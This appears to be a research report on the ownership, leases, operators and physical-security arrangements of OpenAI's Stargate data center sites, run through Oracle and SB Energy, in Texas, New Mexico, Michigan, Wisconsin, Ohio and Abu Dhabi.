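To have somebody removed, OpenAI would start by calling Oracle. The contract between the two companies is documented, but OpenAI's right to have somebody removed is inferred from what large customers usually negotiate. If the contract has no such term, OpenAI can ask Oracle to remove the person but can't require it.

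Oracle might be able to keep the electrician out on its own. The tax registry gives some reason to think that Oracle's staff control the doors, and if they do, they could cancel the electrician's badge in minutes. However, a landlord normally keeps the right to send people in for repairs. Whether Oracle can turn away a particular person depends on the lease, and its terms are not public.

If Oracle cannot do this itself, it has to go to Crusoe, and the evidence is weakest on this point. Crusoe probably has people in Buildings 1 and 2, but its role in the other six is unclear. Oracle can instruct Crusoe directly if the two have a service contract, but has to make the request through its landlord if Crusoe works for the building owners. Crusoe would then tell the subcontractor to send someone else, presumably under a contract that allows it, but this last step is entirely inferred.

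Oracle has a reason to hesitate because the building is already operating. The electrician may be the only person on shift qualified to repair a faulty switchboard, and an outage would interrupt the training run that OpenAI is trying to protect. Oracle has service commitments to its customers and lists failure to meet them as a business risk, so it may want a replacement on site first. Without clear terms, the companies could also argue about who pays for the delay.

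The electrician would probably be removed the same day, whatever the contracts require, because none of these companies would want to defend keeping such a person in the building. A standing rule would be harder to enforce. Background checks on every subcontractor's workers cost money all year, and if a small firm three contracts away stopped doing them, OpenAI might never find out. Because OpenAI can only object to people it knows about, it would need a right to inspect records all the way down the chain.

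### What OpenAI's size gets it

As far as is known, OpenAI takes all the computing power in the eight buildings. It knows where they are, and nearly everyone who works inside them is there to keep its machines running. By contrast, an ordinary cloud customer accepts the provider's standard terms and shares a data center with many others, often without knowing which building its servers are in. It has no say over who enters and usually relies on reports from outside auditors.

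OpenAI may also have influenced the design, though the evidence is slight. The Information wrote in 2025 that Crusoe had "custom-designed" the first two buildings for Oracle and OpenAI, but this does not establish that OpenAI's engineers took part. Siegler writes that Elon Musk's xAI was in line to use the site until about the time construction began. OpenAI therefore probably inherited the basic plan of the first two buildings. It had a better chance to shape the six later ones and the layout of the servers and networks that Oracle installed afterward.

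OpenAI may not legally be Oracle's tenant, because it has a cloud contract rather than a lease. Accountants face a similar question when they decide whether a contract for computing power is a service or a lease. Under US rules, the answer depends partly on whether the customer controls how specific equipment is used. Cape Fear Advisors note that the auditors of the cloud company CoreWeave listed this among the hardest judgments in their audit. A customer that takes every server in a building for years and decides what runs on them must be a borderline case. Oracle has called its large contracts "cloud services agreements", which suggests a service. But control in the accounting sense concerns what the machines are used for, so a company can have it without deciding who enters the building or holds the administrator passwords.

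The opposing view is that a customer of this size gets what it wants regardless of the contract. If the $300 billion figure is right and Oracle has delivered little of it, OpenAI accounts for about 45 percent of Oracle's $664 billion backlog. Oracle's shares rose as much as 3.3 percent after its November post about the contract. A company in that position would be reluctant to refuse a reasonable security request from OpenAI. Crusoe also has a lot at stake. According to Asplund, Crusoe expected $250 million in revenue from the campus in 2026.

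OpenAI also depends on its suppliers. It could not quickly find another 400,000 chips, so a threat to leave mid-contract would not be very believable. Oracle reported in September that demand for its AI computing was still growing faster than supply. When OpenAI dropped the Abilene expansion, Microsoft soon took its place, and Crusoe now has another very large customer to please on the same campus.

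OpenAI's size probably gives it real control over the big decisions that Oracle makes openly and in advance, such as how to separate OpenAI's servers from those of other customers. Its influence over routine matters is likely to be much weaker. For example, a night-shift supervisor at a subcontractor may let someone in without checking a badge, even if Oracle's executives agree to everything OpenAI asks for.

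OpenAI should have the most bargaining power when its contract comes up for renewal, so that would be a good time to ask for stronger flow-down clauses if it wants them. Oracle has leased the Abilene buildings for 15 years and has reportedly sold the computing power for five. When that contract ends, Oracle would still owe eight to ten years of rent, depending on when the five years began, on buildings full of aging servers. Oracle warns in its annual report that its leases and customer contracts typically differ in length.

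## Later Stargate sites where Oracle is the cloud provider

Oracle has taken on the same job at four later U.S. campuses: Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; Saline Township, Michigan; and Port Washington, Wisconsin. At each, a developer constructs the buildings, Oracle is to install the servers, and OpenAI is to use the computing power. All four were still under construction in mid-2026. Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, is harder to classify because an Emirati company is building it and may also own the chips.

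Abilene is still the only one of Oracle's Stargate sites known to be running. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* now lists its computing power as equal to about a million of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Epoch AI had projected that figure for all eight buildings, so it apparently considers the campus complete.

### Oracle's fact sheet and Epoch AI's site pages

On September 23, 2025, the day Oracle and OpenAI announced three of the new sites, Oracle (2025) prepared a fact sheet about them. It is marked "Confidential – Oracle Internal", but Jodey Arrington, the congressman whose district includes Abilene, has posted it on his official website. Most of its figures seem to come from public sources. It is useful here mainly for its list of "Data Center Development Partners" for each site: Crusoe at Abilene, Vantage Data Centers and VoltaGrid in Shackelford County, and STACK Infrastructure and Orion Digital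 Infrastructure in Doña Ana County. Oracle described the Wisconsin site only as "an additional site in the Midwest" and did not mention Michigan. It also did not identify the landowners, building owners or facility operators.

The fact sheet also mentions a possible 600-megawatt expansion near Abilene. According to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, who cites Bloomberg, OpenAI dropped what is apparently this project, and Microsoft has since leased it. There is no sign that anyone has canceled or reassigned the four later US sites.

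Epoch AI's pages are more recent and list a chip owner and a user for each site. Its analysts combine satellite images, permits and company statements, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The images are good evidence of construction because they show roofs, cooling units and generators, but they can't show who owns or uses the chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that the arrangement at a given data center is "often secret". For the US Stargate sites, it took hardware ownership from announcements the companies made in 2025. Its pages therefore summarize what Oracle and OpenAI have announced but do not independently confirm it.

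Epoch AI lists Oracle as the chip owner at all four US sites and marks only its UAE attribution as "likely". Its site pages don't list the building owner or facility operator. The Shackelford page labels the chip owner just "Owner", which a reader could take to mean the owner of the buildings.

When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site will use, it estimates them from what the presumed owner has been buying, so a mistake about the owner could also distort its estimate of computing power. It estimates costs at a flat $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. At that rate, the Michigan buildings would cost about $12 billion, but their owners have arranged $16 billion in financing.

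### Shackelford County, Texas

Vantage Data Centers is constructing ten buildings on its Frontier campus, about 20 kilometers from the Abilene site. The investment firm DigitalBridge backs Vantage, according to the trade publication Wireless Estimator. In August 2025, Vantage announced the campus as its own investment of more than $25 billion. In September 2025, The New York Times reported that Oracle would finance the three new sites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to build five more Stargate data centers in the US* (2025). Both accounts can be true if Vantage pays for the buildings and Oracle pays for the computers.

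State records support Vantage's ownership of the buildings. A June 2026 filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists Vantage Data Centers TX307, LLC as the owner of Building 7. The name suggests that each building has its own company, as at Abilene. The filing puts the cost at $1.15 billion, none of it paid by the tenant, and lists the tenant as "Not Assigned". Vantage may simply have left the field blank, since in December 2025 it had described the campus as part of Oracle and OpenAI's Stargate expansion, according to Construction Owners' *Vantage Breaks Ground on 1.4GW Texas Data Center Campus* (2025).

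Vantage probably also owns the land, but no deed or lease is available to confirm it. The size of the site is also uncertain, because Oracle's fact sheet gives 700 acres and Vantage gives 1,200.

The Shackelford campus is due to get its power from gas engines on the site, whereas Abilene also draws on the grid. That is presumably why Oracle's list of partners includes VoltaGrid, which supplies on-site power systems. If VoltaGrid also runs the engines, OpenAI's computers will depend on the staff and control systems of another company with which OpenAI has no known contract.

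Oracle expected to receive the first building in the second half of 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* estimates that the building will start operating in August 2027, based on the February 2027 construction date in the state filing plus six months for installing and testing equipment. During those six months, Oracle's installers and Vantage's contractors may well be working in the same rooms, which makes it harder to notice an unauthorized person. Epoch AI expects the tenth building to open in November 2028, so construction crews would remain on the campus for more than a year after the first machines start.

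### Doña Ana County, New Mexico

Oracle has described its role most clearly at the New Mexico campus, also known as Project Jupiter. In *Oracle Advances American AI Innovation and Local Economic Prosperity in New Mexico*, Oracle senior vice president Pitcock (2026) wrote that the company is the campus's tenant and will move in after construction, "deploying the latest AI infrastructure for our customer, OpenAI." As at Abilene, Oracle leases the buildings and provides cloud computing to OpenAI under a contract.

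The landlord's identity is less clear. STACK Infrastructure (2025) announced in August 2025 that it was working on the project with BorderPlex Digital Assets, while Oracle's list a month later paired STACK with Orion Digital Infrastructure. Blue Owl, whose funds are part-owners of the Abilene buildings, has also invested, according to Converge Digest's *STACK Infrastructure to Power Stargate AI Data Center Campus in New Mexico*. Any of these companies, or a joint venture among them, could own the buildings.

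The county could even be the legal owner. According to Oracle's fact sheet, county commissioners had just approved an industrial revenue bond for the project. Under this kind of bond in New Mexico, a local government normally takes title to the property and leases it back to the company, which makes negotiated payments instead of paying property tax. Oracle puts those payments at $360 million. Such bonds can cover equipment as well as buildings, so the county might hold formal title to some of the servers that Epoch AI attributes to Oracle. The county would not run anything, so property records could give a misleading picture of who controls the campus.

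In its *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026), sent in July, Oracle told state regulators that the campus would need a dedicated team to run its "electrical, mechanical, server, and network systems". If that team works for Oracle, Oracle will be the facility operator as well as the compute operator. But Oracle doesn't name the team's employer in the letter, and it also promised work to local vendors and contractors. STACK is another plausible facility operator, since it describes itself as a data center operator.

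Since Oracle wrote its fact sheet, the power plan has changed from gas turbines to as much as 2.45 gigawatts of Bloom Energy fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity without burning it. In January, Pitcock described a campus power system that would operate independently of the public grid. If that is still the plan, OpenAI's machines will depend unusually heavily on whoever runs the fuel cells.

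In July, Oracle was still asking the state to approve the air permit for the new design. Epoch AI found no working buildings in a June image. It projects completion at the end of 2028, a year later than the date in a stormwater permit, because it considered the permit's schedule optimistic. Residents were asking whether chile and pecan farms could coexist with the campus, according to Michigan Public's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves* (2026).

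### Saline Township, Michigan

The owners of the buildings are better documented in Michigan than at the other three later US sites. In April, Related Digital (2026) announced $16 billion in financing for the Michigan campus, called The Barn. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026), which represented Related Digital, describes a joint venture between its client and funds affiliated with the investment firm Blackstone. Funds managed by PIMCO, a large bond investor, are the anchor investors in the debt. The arrangement closely resembles Crusoe's joint venture at Abilene.

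Blue Owl reportedly considered investing and then withdrew. According to Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal*, investors and lenders were wary of the project and of Oracle, and some of their concerns were about Oracle's lease. So Oracle can end up with different landlords even when the deals have the same form, because investors judge each project separately.

In June, Oracle (2026) described the Michigan campus as "purpose-built exclusively for Oracle and OpenAI" and said the first of its three buildings was nearing completion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* describes only groundwork for that building in a March image, so Oracle probably meant the shell. The whole project is due by the end of 2027 according to ENR's *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals*, while Epoch AI estimates it will be finished by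 the end of 2028.

The local utility, DTE Energy, will supply all the power, so the site has no main power plant. Michigan's attorney general has gone to the Court of Appeals to challenge the state's fast approval of DTE's supply contracts.

### Port Washington, Wisconsin

Vantage is also the developer in Wisconsin, where it is building four data centers on a campus called Lighthouse. It announced the $15 billion-plus project with OpenAI and Oracle in October 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The land came from Cloverleaf Infrastructure, a company that provides sites with power already arranged, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Oracle announce Stargate data center site in Wisconsin*. Vantage may have since bought the land.

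The industry directory Baxtel is inconsistent about who leases the campus. It lists Vantage as the landlord and Oracle as the owner and operator of the servers, but also states that OpenAI leases the campus from Vantage. If OpenAI were the tenant, it could negotiate access rules with Vantage directly. However, w.media's *OpenAI, Oracle and Vantage Data Centers announce Stargate data center site* (2025) describes the site as part of the same 4.5-gigawatt partnership as the New Mexico campus, so Oracle is more likely to be the tenant.

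In a July 2026 image, two buildings had about half their roofs and a third building had half its foundation, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*. Epoch AI expects the whole Wisconsin campus to be running by the end of 2028.

### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a planned 1-gigawatt cluster on a larger campus in Abu Dhabi. Khazna Data Centres, a subsidiary of the Emirati AI company G42, is building it, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). OpenAI is the main user. Oracle's Larry Ellison has said the finished site will connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to advanced AI models. The site may therefore use much of its capacity to answer requests from customers in the region.

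When the partners announced the project in May 2025, they said G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, according to Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*. A week earlier, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) had described the wider campus as "operated in partnership with several US companies", which would allow G42 to operate part of it. Khazna is a data center company, so the most likely division is that Khazna runs the buildings, Oracle runs the computers and OpenAI runs its models, though the partners have not confirmed this.

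Chip ownership is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner, but notes that reported export agreements may allow G42, Oracle or both to acquire 100,000 advanced chips a year. If G42 owns the chips and Oracle runs them, the arrangement would differ from the US sites, where the same company does both.

The published US export rules don't settle who runs the machines at Stargate UAE. The first US licenses for chips bound for the UAE excluded G42. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that only data centers managed by approved American operators would be eligible, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. In November 2025, however, the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That is enough for about 100 megawatts, according to Just Security's *The Trump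 Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, or half of Stargate UAE's first phase.

G42's approval came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish them. The requirements may require an American operator, but outsiders cannot check. According to AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*, G42 said its own compliance framework, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern how it deploys the chips.

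Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that a July 2026 rule allows advanced chips to go to the UAE without a license if the company that finally receives them and everyone who uses them are on an approved list. OpenAI and Oracle are on the list. G42 is too, but its place expires on April 6, 2027, unless it becomes a US company by then. In Covington's account, the rule does not require an American company to run the servers or the building. G42 therefore has a reason to restructure as an American company or to leave later purchases to Oracle or OpenAI.

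Export controls here are also meant mainly to keep chips and computing power away from China, not to prevent the theft of model weights. G42 could follow them perfectly while its building staff had more access to OpenAI's servers than OpenAI would like. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. That access would therefore be more sensitive than at a US site.

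The site also faces a military threat. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces warned that Stargate UAE was a potential target. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the UAE would probably spread the rest of the 5-gigawatt campus across the country. Dispersal would reduce the damage from any one attack but give the operators more locations to guard. The sources said the first phase would continue with added protection, and G42 said work was progressing as planned.

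*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the first two buildings, which are meant to provide 200 megawatts, were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that Khazna is now commissioning them, which involves testing systems such as power and cooling before normal use. The first phase has therefore missed its earlier third-quarter target, and no one has publicly confirmed that OpenAI is using it yet.

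### One compute operator, several landlords

The table shows the best available answer for each role. "Unknown" means that no public source reliably identifies the company.

| Site | Landowner | Developer | Building owner | Facility operator | Chip owner | User | Sources and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Unknown | Vantage | A Vantage company (Building 7); probably similar companies for the rest | Unknown | Oracle | OpenAI | Oracle, September 2025; Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, June 2026; Epoch AI, July 2026 |
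| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Unknown | STACK, with BorderPlex | Unknown | Unknown | Oracle | OpenAI | STACK Infrastructure, August 2025; Pitcock, January 2026; Epoch AI, July 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Unknown | Related Digital | Joint venture of Related Digital and Blackstone funds | Unknown | Oracle | OpenAI | Gibson Dunn, May 2026; Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Unknown | Vantage | Probably Vantage | Unknown | Oracle | OpenAI | SiliconANGLE, October 2025; Epoch AI, May 2026; Baxtel, undated |
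| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | Unknown | Khazna, part of G42 | Unknown; probably a G42 company | Unclear; the partners named OpenAI and Oracle | Probably G42 | OpenAI | Middle East AI News, May 2025; Epoch AI, November 2026 |

Counting Abilene, Oracle is the cloud provider at five US campuses, which have four developers among them. OpenAI can negotiate rules for the servers once, with Oracle, and Oracle can apply them at all five campuses. Rules for guards and electricians have to go into a separate lease or service contract at each campus, and Vantage may accept terms that Related Digital refuses. But a flaw in Oracle's cloud software or a dishonest Oracle administrator could affect all five campuses, while poor security at Vantage would affect two.

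OpenAI has had a better chance to influence the later contracts than it had at Abilene, where some agreements predated its own. It reached its 4.5-gigawatt agreement with Oracle in July 2025, and land clearing at Shackelford, the earliest of the four later campuses, began that August. Oracle could therefore have written OpenAI's security requirements into the leases from the start, although none of the leases is public.

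The number of people with regular access is also hard to establish. Oracle promised in its fact sheet more than 1,500 permanent jobs "onsite" in New Mexico, but by January 2026 Pitcock was writing of up to 1,500 "onsite or in the county". In Michigan, Oracle and its partners expect more than 450 permanent jobs on the site itself. The Michigan figure is probably a better guide to how many people will work at one of these campuses. Even at that level, Oracle, the landlord or their contractors will have to vet several hundred people.

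## Sites that SoftBank's SB Energy builds and OpenAI leases directly

OpenAI rents the buildings at two later sites, in Milam County, Texas, and Pike County, Ohio, directly from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy. SB Energy started in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and moved into data centers only in 2025. As of mid-November 2026, it had no data centers in operation.

### Milam County, Texas

In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had signed a lease for a 1.2-gigawatt data center in Milam County and had chosen SB Energy to "build and operate" it. *MoFo Advises on SB Energy Investment* (2026), published by SoftBank's law firm, Morrison Foerster, confirms the parties to the lease. SB Energy handles construction and power, while OpenAI supplies the design. OpenAI can therefore decide where the machine rooms, doors and loading docks go, which it probably couldn't do for the first two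 buildings at Abilene.

State records fit this account. An April 2026 filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists Milam County Data Center LLC as the owner of the first building and an OpenAI contact as the tenant. The owner is presumably an SB Energy subsidiary, though the form does not list its parent company. The single-story building covers about 549,000 square feet and has four data halls, a loading dock and offices. The applicant estimated the cost at $470 million, none of it from the tenant, and planned to finish by October 15, 2026.

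JF Holdings owned the land in June 2025, and SB Energy expected to buy it, according to The Real Deal's *SB Energy’s $3B data center bet wants tenants for tax breaks* (2025). SB Energy has probably bought it by now, because the state filing lists October 2025 as the start of construction, but only a deed could confirm the purchase.

The site may also be smaller than the 1.2 gigawatts OpenAI announced. SB Energy's *Digital Infrastructure* page gives the site's total capacity as about 750 megawatts. Part of the gap is probably because the companies are counting different things. The 750 megawatts is the power available to the computers alone, while OpenAI's figure may include cooling and electrical losses. SB Energy's small Cosmos data center in Austin needs a 70-megawatt supply for 50 megawatts of computers. At the same ratio, Milam would need about 1.05 gigawatts, which is still less than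 OpenAI announced.

### PORTS-Pike, Ohio

The second lease is about ten times larger. On August 17, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would take about 8 gigawatts of computing load at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus, on and around a former government uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI will start paying rent on each part only when that part is ready. It expects the first 800 megawatts to be ready in 2028 and construction to continue until 2032.

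The deal consists of 17 separate leases, according to SentiSense's *SB Energy files for IPO backed by Nvidia's $3 billion investment*, a page on an investment site. Separate leases would make it easier to finance the campus in pieces. They might also let OpenAI lose one building and keep the others, unless the leases contain a cross-default clause, which makes a missed payment on one lease a default on all of them.

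SB Energy probably owns only part of the campus's land. Its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, an application to speed up federal permits, places the data center on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the government's property and refers to private land that the company owns. OpenAI, however, describes the project as covering both private land and cleaned-up land that the Department of Energy controls. A federal agency could therefore own the land under some of OpenAI's buildings and keep rights to enter it.

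Other organizations will supply the power. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts to come largely through the utility AEP's existing equipment. Beyond that, the campus needs new power plants, including up to 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation. SB Energy wrote in its share prospectus that "we do not expect to own or operate the gas-fired generation facilities", as quoted in Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy’s IPO filing* (2026). Latitude Media reports that a different SoftBank affiliate is developing them and that the US government will own them. The operator is unknown. OpenAI's direct lease therefore doesn't give it a direct contract with every organization that could cut the power.

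Much of this campus may never be built. According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, the first gas project covers only about 2 gigawatts, and its developer hopes to start construction in early 2027. Federal agencies aimed to finish important parts of their current review in late December 2026. In July, Ohio regulators found a water-quality permit application incomplete and asked for more information, which delays the permit but does not deny it.

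### Lordstown

SoftBank has another Ohio site at Lordstown, one of the five that the Stargate partners announced in September 2025. Epoch AI still counted one Ohio site in April 2026. This was presumably Lordstown, because OpenAI did not lease PORTS-Pike until August. SB Energy's registration filing of November 19 covers only Cosmos, Milam County and PORTS-Pike, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026).

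SB Energy therefore seems to have no data center contract at Lordstown. SoftBank could hold the site through another subsidiary, use it for something else or have dropped the project.

### Nvidia's guarantee

Nvidia is the only supplier of AI computing equipment at PORTS-Pike, and it also guarantees part of the value of OpenAI's leases there. The guarantee makes it easier for SB Energy to borrow, because OpenAI does not yet have the credit rating that lenders usually want from a tenant on this scale.

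The guarantee is a residual value guarantee, a promise that a property will still be worth a set amount if the tenant stops paying. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* compares it to the arrangement behind a car lease. Suppose Nvidia guarantees that the lease on one building is worth at least $10 billion, and OpenAI stops paying with $15 billion of rent left on the lease. If SB Energy finds a new tenant whose lease is worth $7 billion, Nvidia pays the $3 billion difference. If the new lease is worth $10 billion or more, Nvidia pays nothing. If Nvidia had guaranteed all the rent instead, it would owe $8 billion with the $7 billion tenant.

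Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal* quotes the terms of Nvidia's guarantee from its filing with US securities regulators. Nvidia must pay up to $105 billion in total if OpenAI fails to pay rent, or becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease as a result. OpenAI must repay whatever Nvidia pays, though that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. The guarantee ends after 20 years, or earlier if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

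Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes the company's support as covering "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a residual value, so The Next Web's headline separates rent from buildings too sharply. The guaranteed amount also includes power and transmission costs, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. That probably explains why the cap is so high. SB Energy expects to spend about $173 billion on data centers with 8.8 gigawatts of computing load, which works out to roughly $84 billion for the 4.25 gigawatts that Nvidia has agreed to support.

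The original proposal was for a larger guarantee, but Nvidia cut it back because investors were worried about the risk, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*. Nvidia can choose to support the remaining 3.75 gigawatts later. If it doesn't, OpenAI has to find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE.

The guarantee could also affect the security of OpenAI's models. After a default, Nvidia may take over the lease, have SB Energy look for another tenant, start a sale, let the lease end, or put off the decision for up to a year while paying some of the costs. Another company could then control a building that still holds OpenAI's servers, with model weights on their drives. OpenAI would want the right to wipe or remove the drives first, which the published terms do not cover, and if it were insolvent it might not have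 the staff to do it.

### What SB Energy has told investors

SB Energy published a prospectus on September 1, 2026, for a planned sale of shares on the Nasdaq exchange. According to Quartr's summary of the prospectus, SB Energy provides a finished building with everything "through the rack", and customers bring the servers and chips. Under this arrangement, SB Energy would operate the facility and the customer would have to arrange the computing.

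Customers sign long-term leases and service level agreements, according to Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy*. A service level agreement typically sets targets for measures such as power supply and temperature, and reduces the customer's payments if the operator misses them. These agreements would give OpenAI a contract with the company that runs the power and cooling at PORTS-Pike and Milam. OpenAI is not known to have such a contract at Abilene. It is unknown whether the agreements also cover guards, visitor records or background checks.

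Reporters covering the prospectus have focused on money. They have not reported on the landlord's right to enter OpenAI's buildings, the full list of events that count as default, or whether OpenAI's leases are triple net, meaning that the tenant pays the running costs. The Cosmos lease is triple net, according to the law firm Milbank (2026), but its tenant is a SoftBank affiliate, so OpenAI may have negotiated different terms. Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026) reports that the Cosmos lease runs for 15 years and is worth about $2.5 billion in rent.

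SB Energy warns investors that it is "substantially dependent on OpenAI". The OpenAI sites, Milam and PORTS-Pike, make up more than 99 percent of its contracted computing load. SiliconANGLE counts Cosmos as a third OpenAI site, which would bring the figure to 100 percent, but the prospectus lists SoftBank as the Cosmos customer.

SB Energy has almost no record of operating data centers. Renaissance Capital reports that it has 223 employees, and SB Energy says it "plan[s] to operate" data centers. In 2025 it bought Studio 151, a firm that builds and operates them, so some of those employees probably have relevant experience. But OpenAI expects 2,500 long-term jobs at PORTS-Pike alone. Even if OpenAI fills a large share of those jobs itself, SB Energy will have to recruit many technicians or hire contractors. Hiring contractors would raise the problem of flow-down clauses again, because SB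 Energy would have to pass OpenAI's rules on to them.

### SoftBank and OpenAI on both sides of the lease

SoftBank controls SB Energy, the landlord, and owns part of OpenAI, the tenant. It led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in 2025, according to a news item on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Higher rent therefore benefits SoftBank through SB Energy but reduces the value of its stake in OpenAI. Stargate LLC, a joint venture of SoftBank and OpenAI, has no known part in either lease.

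OpenAI has a stake in SB Energy. In January, it and SoftBank each agreed to invest $500 million in the company. OpenAI also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. SentiSense puts that price at one cent per share. OpenAI holds about 4 million warrants, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* (2026).

SB Energy gave OpenAI the warrants as part of a package to win it as the main tenant at Milam, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. They were worth $3.6 billion when issued and $5.5 billion at the end of June 2026. SB Energy accounts for them as a discount on rent. The company estimates its future data center revenue at about $430 billion, and Milam's share by capacity would be around $37 billion. The warrants were therefore worth very roughly a tenth of the Milam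 rent when issued.

These connections give OpenAI some influence over SB Energy, which can't easily refuse a reasonable request from a shareholder that is also almost its only data center customer. They may also weaken OpenAI's incentive to complain. If OpenAI publicly accused SB Energy of poor security, it would lower the value of its own shares and warrants in SB Energy and embarrass one of its largest investors. The companies would have good reason to settle such a dispute in private, so outsiders might never hear about it.

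Nvidia also has a financial interest in the arrangement. It sells the chips, guarantees the leases and has agreed to invest in SB Energy. Nvidia denies that this is circular financing, saying "OpenAI will pay the lease." That is a fair description of normal conditions, but Nvidia still risks having to cover OpenAI's rent so that SB Energy can build data centers for Nvidia's chips.

### The postponed share sale

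SB Energy does not appear to have sold shares to the public as of early December 2026. In August it reportedly hoped to do so as early as September, with bankers aiming to raise $5 billion to $7 billion. In October, The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the sale might slip into 2027. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026) attributes the delay to falling demand for shares in data center and AI cloud companies. SB Energy had not given up on the sale by November 19, when it updated its registration filing.

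A delay to SB Energy's share sale would hold up money from Nvidia as well as from the public, because Nvidia has committed to buy $1.5 billion of shares at the listing price. It would also delay about 1.73 million of OpenAI's warrants, which take effect when the sale goes ahead. SB Energy had just under $1 billion in cash that it could spend freely at the end of September, so it will need to borrow most of the cost of its data centers with or without the sale. Lenders will look mainly at OpenAI's leases and Nvidia's guarantee.

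Companies publicly traded in the United States must report serious cyberattacks to investors. SB Energy probably has no such duty until it lists its shares, so a breach of its building-control network could stay private unless another company or a regulator disclosed it.

### Who will own and run the servers

No public source establishes who will own the servers at Milam or PORTS-Pike. OpenAI is the most likely compute operator at both sites, though the evidence is stronger for PORTS-Pike, in Ohio.

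Nvidia wrote in its August explanation of the deal that "OpenAI will build and operate a world-class AI factory at PORTS-Pike." In a joint announcement with SB Energy the same day, Nvidia (2026) wrote that SB Energy would build, own and operate the data center. The statements are consistent if "data center" means the buildings and "AI factory" means the computers inside them. This reading is probably right, because Nvidia uses "AI factory" for a system of chips, networks and software, and SB Energy describes its own work as ending at the rack.

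While the parties were still negotiating, Oladimeji (2026) reported in *OpenAI in Early Talks for 10GW Data Center Lease in Ohio* that OpenAI would control the infrastructure and deploy Nvidia hardware. OpenAI's own announcement describes the company only as the customer that "will utilize capacity at the site".

The evidence that OpenAI provides the servers at Milam is mostly SB Energy's general statement that its customers provide them. The Financial Times report that OpenAI would operate the site is also consistent with this, if "operate" refers to the computers.

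The company that runs the servers may not own them. Nvidia estimates that one generation of its equipment at PORTS-Pike would be about 1.5 million GPUs and cost $150 billion to $200 billion, apparently for the first 4.25 gigawatts. That is about twice the likely cost of the buildings, and Nvidia expects several upgrades over the 20 years. OpenAI may not want to pay for all of this up front, so it could rent the chips from a finance company or from Nvidia, or bring in a cloud provider that owns and runs them. The cloud provider would then hold the administrator passwords, so another company would again have that control even though OpenAI rented the building.

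Nvidia will also have people close to the machines. It is working with OpenAI on design, testing and commissioning. Engineers who test new servers need deep access to the hardware and the management network, though the companies could withdraw that access before OpenAI loads any model weights.

### More control and more work

A direct lease gives OpenAI possession of the building and a contract with the company that runs it, but OpenAI has to do or arrange several jobs that Oracle does at Abilene.

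| Job | Abilene | Milam County and PORTS-Pike |
|---|---|---|
| Renting the buildings | Oracle, reportedly for 15 years | OpenAI, for 20 years at PORTS-Pike |
| Paying for the servers | Probably Oracle for nearly all of them | OpenAI or a company it chooses |
| Running the servers and networks | Oracle | Probably OpenAI |
| Running power and cooling | Probably Crusoe in two buildings; unclear in six | SB Energy |
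| Enforcing the lease against the landlord | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Wiping or destroying old drives | Presumably Oracle | Presumably OpenAI or the owner of the servers |

If an electrician photographed server racks at PORTS-Pike, OpenAI could contact SB Energy directly instead of going through Oracle, because SB Energy will run the building and hire the contractors. As the tenant, OpenAI would normally also decide who enters the data halls, apart from any access the lease reserves for the landlord. A cloud customer would have to negotiate for each of these advantages.

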